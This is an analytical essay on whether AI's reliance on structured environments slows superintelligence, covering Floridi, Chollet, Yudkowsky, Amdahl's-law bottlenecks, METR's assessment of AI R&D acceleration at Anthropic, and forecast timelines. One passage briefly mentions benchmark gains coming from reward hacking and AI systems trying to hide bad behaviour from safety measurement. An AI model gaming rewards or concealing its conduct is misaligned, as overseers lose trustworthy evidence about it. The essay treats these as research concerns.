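In his 2016 preface, Scaruffi gives dependence on structured environments as one of five reasons not to fear AI. He also says that most of AI's achievements are unimpressive, that earlier periods saw progress just as fast, that people have lived with superhuman machines for centuries, and that the future of human intelligence is the bigger worry. Refuting the dependence claim would not refute these other four reasons.

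He wrote that real progress in AI since its founding had been "negligible". That claim is no longer reasonable after the mathematical proofs of 2026, but his example of a superhuman machine is still a good one. A clock measures hours, minutes and seconds more accurately than any person can, yet centuries of better clocks brought machines no closer to surpassing people at anything else.

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) calls true AI "not logically impossible, but … utterly implausible". He compares belief in it to belief in Bertrand Russell's imagined teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Being unable to disprove the teapot is no reason to believe it exists. He attributes the success of today's machines largely to enveloping, which means adapting environments to suit machines.

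He also warns against assuming that trends will continue. *The Economist* once jokingly calculated from turkeys' growth since 1929 that they would be as big as people in 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens. The warning is fair, but it doesn't help predict when superintelligence might arrive, because a curve that flattens just above human ability and one that flattens far above it can look the same today.

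Floridi's conclusion conflicts less with forecasts of superintelligence than it seems to. He expects machines to do more and more tasks better than people, including some beyond human ability. He denies that they will do so by thinking, but accepts that the dispute becomes "a linguistic debate" if thinking just means performing well. He could still deny that a machine was intelligent even if it far exceeded the best people at practically every intellectual task, which is how most forecasts define superintelligence.

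One of Floridi's supporting observations, that no AI had passed the Turing test, is out of date. He called the test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, a very low bar. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the model was instructed to play a particular character. Floridi considered passing the test necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so the result removes one of his reasons for doubt but doesn't show, by his standard, that the model is intelligent.

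### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet's *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) gives the most developed argument that intelligence depends on its environment in a way that makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random search when results are averaged over every possible problem. Any intelligence must therefore suit some problems better than others. The human brain suits human life, and Chollet doubts that a newly created human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body.

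He adds that a brain achieves little without its surroundings. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop ordinary human abilities, and people with extremely high IQs seldom achieve much more than people with moderately high ones. He infers that circumstances, rather than brains, usually limit achievement. Most of the thinking people rely on takes place in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions. No single brain has designed something more intelligent than itself, so he sees no reason to expect a single machine to do so.

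Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He pointed out that the theorem averages over worlds with no order, while the actual world is extremely orderly. Human brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, but they were good enough at finding patterns to put people on the Moon. An intelligence can therefore be specialised for orderly worlds in general, which is all that superintelligence would require.

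This reply also weakens the dependence claim, because much of the order Yudkowsky has in mind comes from nature. A machine that learned from physical regularities would need structure, but people would not have to build it.

Raising chimpanzees among people tests how much surroundings contribute to intelligence. From 1947, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the difficulty, but other chimpanzees raised among people have not learned to read novels or do algebra. Human thinking may depend mostly on civilisation, but only a certain kind of brain can make use of it, so improving the brain can matter a great deal even when the surroundings stay the same.

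Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence. After only days of playing against itself, it surpassed what people had learned about Go over many centuries. Chollet's side can answer that Go is a closed world with perfect rules, and that no such shortcut exists for medicine or politics. Both points seem right. Self-play shows that a machine doesn't need a civilisation's knowledge when the rules are complete. The proofs of 2026 extend this to a much larger field, though the models that produced them also drew on what people had written.

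If intelligence grows through large numbers of minds that share tools and results, as Chollet's view of civilisation holds, then a population of AI agents matters more than one brilliant machine, though he did not draw this implication. Developers can run thousands of copies of the same model, and each copy can read what the others have found. His argument gives reason to doubt that a lone machine could become superintelligent by rewriting itself, but much less reason to doubt that many copies working together could.

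His strongest point is about diminishing returns. Science already improves itself, since better instruments lead to discoveries that lead to better instruments, but Chollet thinks it has advanced at a roughly steady rate while the number of scientists has risen enormously. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found a similar pattern in computer chips, where keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In the growth model dA/dt = kAʳ, harder discoveries make r smaller, which could prevent an explosion even if machines needed no help from people.

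### How much disorder must a superintelligence handle?

A superintelligence can rely on structure, because the people it must surpass rely on it too. A mathematician has a library and a quiet room, and a manager has a calendar, a budget and employees who mostly do what they agreed to. The machine has to outperform them in the conditions they work in.

A machine's performance can also drop more than people's when conditions get worse and still be better than theirs. Suppose an expert succeeds at 60% of tasks in tidy surroundings and 50% in messy ones, while a machine succeeds at 95% and 55%. The machine's success rate falls by 40 percentage points and the expert's by only ten, but the machine still does better in both settings. BACKDROP found large drops of this kind among AI agents, but without human scores we can't tell whether the agents fell below people.

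There is good evidence that machines are much more reliable in structured environments, but in some areas they can already work outside them. Robots have made beds in unprepared homes, for example. The difference in reliability suggests that machines will become superhuman at different times in different areas, soonest where the structure is best, rather than that superintelligence as a whole will be delayed.

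### AI research as a structured environment

AI research is one of the best-structured fields, which makes it more convenient for a machine than most other sciences. To improve how a model learns, a researcher can change a few lines of code, train a small model, and compare one number with the result from the old code. The materials are digital, a computer records every step, and many experiments finish within hours.

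*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into stages in which researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and collecting data, which AI agents do well. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and people have to watch it for failures and sometimes step in. Choosing ideas looks like the least structured stage, although Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

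Self-improvement does not require AI to handle disorderly settings, such as a bus ride in Haiti. If AI can improve AI in a well-ordered setting, its dependence on such settings need not prevent self-improvement, and the improved models may then cope better in less orderly ones. Machines can also build some of their own training environments, which undermines the premise that people must build them all.

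However, a setting that suits a machine can mislead it. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a higher benchmark score may come from reward hacking. Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide bad behaviour. If progress is fastest where results can be checked reliably, dependence on built environments could leave safety research behind without delaying more powerful models.

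### The bottleneck formula

The parts of research that AI cannot speed up limit how much the whole can accelerate. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share s of the work k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s of a year, and the accelerated part now takes s/k. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967.

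| Share of work AI speeds up (s) | Speed-up if that work is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that work takes no time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

Making AI faster helps less and less. With s at 80%, raising k from 10 to 100 raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Raising s from 80% to 95% while leaving k at 10 nearly doubles the speed-up, to 6.9. When AI does 80% of the original work ten times faster, the remaining 20% takes up 71% of the shortened project, so people have a strong reason to automate that work next.

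The share s grows when a model becomes able to handle another stage, such as choosing ideas as well as coding them. It also grows when people rearrange a stage to suit the model, as Autor's engineers did with the warehouse. For example, someone might write an automatic test for something a researcher used to judge by eye.

If s grows only when people restructure the work, as the dependence claim holds, human effort sets the pace. If AI also does the restructuring, better models raise s, a higher s speeds up research, and faster research produces better models. The formula treats s as a fixed number, so it cannot be used to tell which is happening.

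Some of the remaining work is waiting for computers to run experiments, which even a perfect AI researcher would have to do. But a better researcher can learn the same thing from fewer experiments. If waiting takes up 30% of a project, a researcher who needs half as many experiments cuts the wait to 15% of the project's original length. Running fewer experiments takes good judgement about which ones are worth running, and choosing them is part of the least structured stage of the work.

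The formula can also give too low an estimate, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding had been half of their work and AI had sped up only that half, they could have finished at most twice as many projects with the same mix of work, and so merged at most twice as much code.

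They must therefore have changed how they worked, perhaps by testing ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to test. Some of the extra code is probably long-winded or barely useful. If research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, a common kind of assumption in economics, eight times the code would produce 2.8 times the research at the same quality, or twice the research at half the quality.

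### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders seldom see whether any of this is happening inside AI companies. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

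The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

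METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure. Progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. By the bottleneck formula, speeding up only 46% of the work tenfold would achieve this. A company can therefore gain a lot from AI while people still do, or wait for, more than half of what research involves. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there.

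METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that apart from one jump in the spring of 2026, the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The size of the effect surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

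*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for forecasts, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and estimates of how efficiently Anthropic's methods are improving. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

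METR did have some independence. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it criticised the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

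The assessment is strong evidence against the view that dependence on structure prevents AI from speeding up its own development. It is much weaker evidence about skill outside structured settings, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. For example, a model can improve twice as fast on benchmarks without getting any better at finding out which colleague has a missing file.

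### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind came to nearly the opposite conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

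The bottleneck formula shows how such figures can be consistent with little acceleration. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of research time, and AI makes it only twice as fast because people have to keep guiding it. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 1.18, which would be easy to miss in a noisy index. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of either s or k.

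In an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. His statement and the October finding answer different questions. If discoveries get harder every year, AI's help might be a major factor in keeping progress steady without accelerating it. The interview also came after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and the head of a laboratory has commercial reasons to sound optimistic. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, but it covers an earlier period.

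Anthropic and Google may also just measure progress differently, and Anthropic may use its models more heavily in research. With only two companies to compare, it is too early to say which is typical.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products, getting people to adopt them, and the slower changes that organisations make around them. They argue that methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages are limited by how fast people, laws and institutions adapt.

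Narayanan and Kapoor's account is close to the history of the electric motor. It also partly resembles the dependence claim, because they think developers must learn much of what they need from real use. A driverless car company cannot find every rare situation in a simulator, and it can expand only as fast as safety allows. They argue that this need for feedback limits how fast AI can progress in risky areas.

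They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea. People have always increased their abilities with tools, so they think machines should be compared with people who have good tools, not with people who have none. They expected AI to far outperform such people in relatively few intellectual tasks. As tests, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

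Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that people had adopted chatbots unusually quickly, often without waiting for their employers, and argued that AI able to do AI research would not have to wait for the rest of the economy. The second point matters more, because an AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, with no regulator to satisfy and few customers to retrain. The slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore hardly apply inside the company.

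Both sides later narrowed their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean harmless, predictable or unimportant. In November 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built a much stronger kind of general AI, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon that could happen.

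The events of 2026 count against part of the original essay. OpenAI's internal model made progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems, most of which people with good tools had presumably already tried. The essay's account of adoption has held up much better, since most firms still report that AI has changed employment little or not at all.

### Three forecasts

People who argue about when superintelligence will arrive often have different events in mind, and dependence on structure affects them very differently.

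Dependence on built environments does least to delay superhuman AI research, because code, metrics and quick feedback already exist there and the companies that want the automation also control the workplace. The main obstacles are limited computing power, discoveries that are getting harder to make, and stages of research that lack good checks. Only the last has much to do with how the environment is structured.

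The claim matters most for superhuman skill in unfamiliar settings. With such skill, a machine could, for example, join a struggling company, work out whom to trust and do better than an experienced manager, or a robot could do an electrician's job in a house it had never seen. The best robot systems still failed at least 87% of new tasks at real sites in 2026, and AI agents succeeded about half as often when other people interfered with their instructions. This gap could close without people making the settings tidier, since METR found that performance on messy tasks improved about as fast as on tidy ones, but its comparison ran only to early 2025.

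Economy-wide automation also depends on structure because even a machine that can cope with disorder has to fit into records, contracts and habits that people built around human workers. This is why AT&T took decades to replace its operators. Physical work adds further delays. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

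The three forecasts are connected because superhuman AI research could bring the developments in the other two sooner. Suppose better robots are ten years away at the present pace, and half the work is research on a computer and half is physical trials. If AI makes the computer half four times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6, times as fast, and the ten years become about six. AI might also design simulators that replace some of the trials, which would raise s and shorten the wait further.

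### The AI Futures Project's dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its authors all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal.

Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's similar extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly nearly complete by the end of that year. Because both forecasts rely on the same company's data, they should count for less than two independent ones. If Anthropic's true speed-up is nearer METR's lower figure of 1.3, or Google's experience is more typical, both dates could be too early.

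Superintelligence also requires more than automating AI research, because it means beating experts at virtually everything. Replacing the best AI researchers requires skill in a well-structured field, where Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement. To reach superintelligence, either those gains have to carry over to work that is hard to check, which Epoch AI is cautious about, or automated researchers have to build systems that can do that work. Someone who accepts the dependence claim could therefore agree with the AI Futures Project about AI research in 2027 and still expect superintelligence to take many more years.

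### Does "automation is an effect" imply a date?

Scaruffi's historical claim implies very little about timing, because an effect can follow its cause quickly or slowly. Farmers in the flooded Mississippi counties bought far more machinery within thirteen years of losing their workers. The first working difference engine came about sixty years after de Prony divided up the work of calculating his tables.

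Where the claim does suggest an order of automation, it puts AI research near the front. If machines take over work that people have already organised by rules, AI research is well prepared because it runs on code and benchmarks. If expensive labour triggers automation, AI researchers are among the most expensive workers. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule, a company that pays a researcher $1 million a year would gain by replacing that researcher with two AI agents of half the ability, as long as each cost less than $500,000 a year. Both versions of the historical claim that concern where machines come from therefore suggest that the work that could lead to superintelligence would be automated early.

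The claim bears more on who can change the date of superintelligence than on the date itself. If automation follows from what companies pay for, what investors expect and what governments allow, then these groups can bring superintelligence forward or put it off, whereas they could only wait for it if technology developed entirely independently of human choices. The AI Futures Project accounts for this influence in its forecast by making an exception for a deliberate slowdown.
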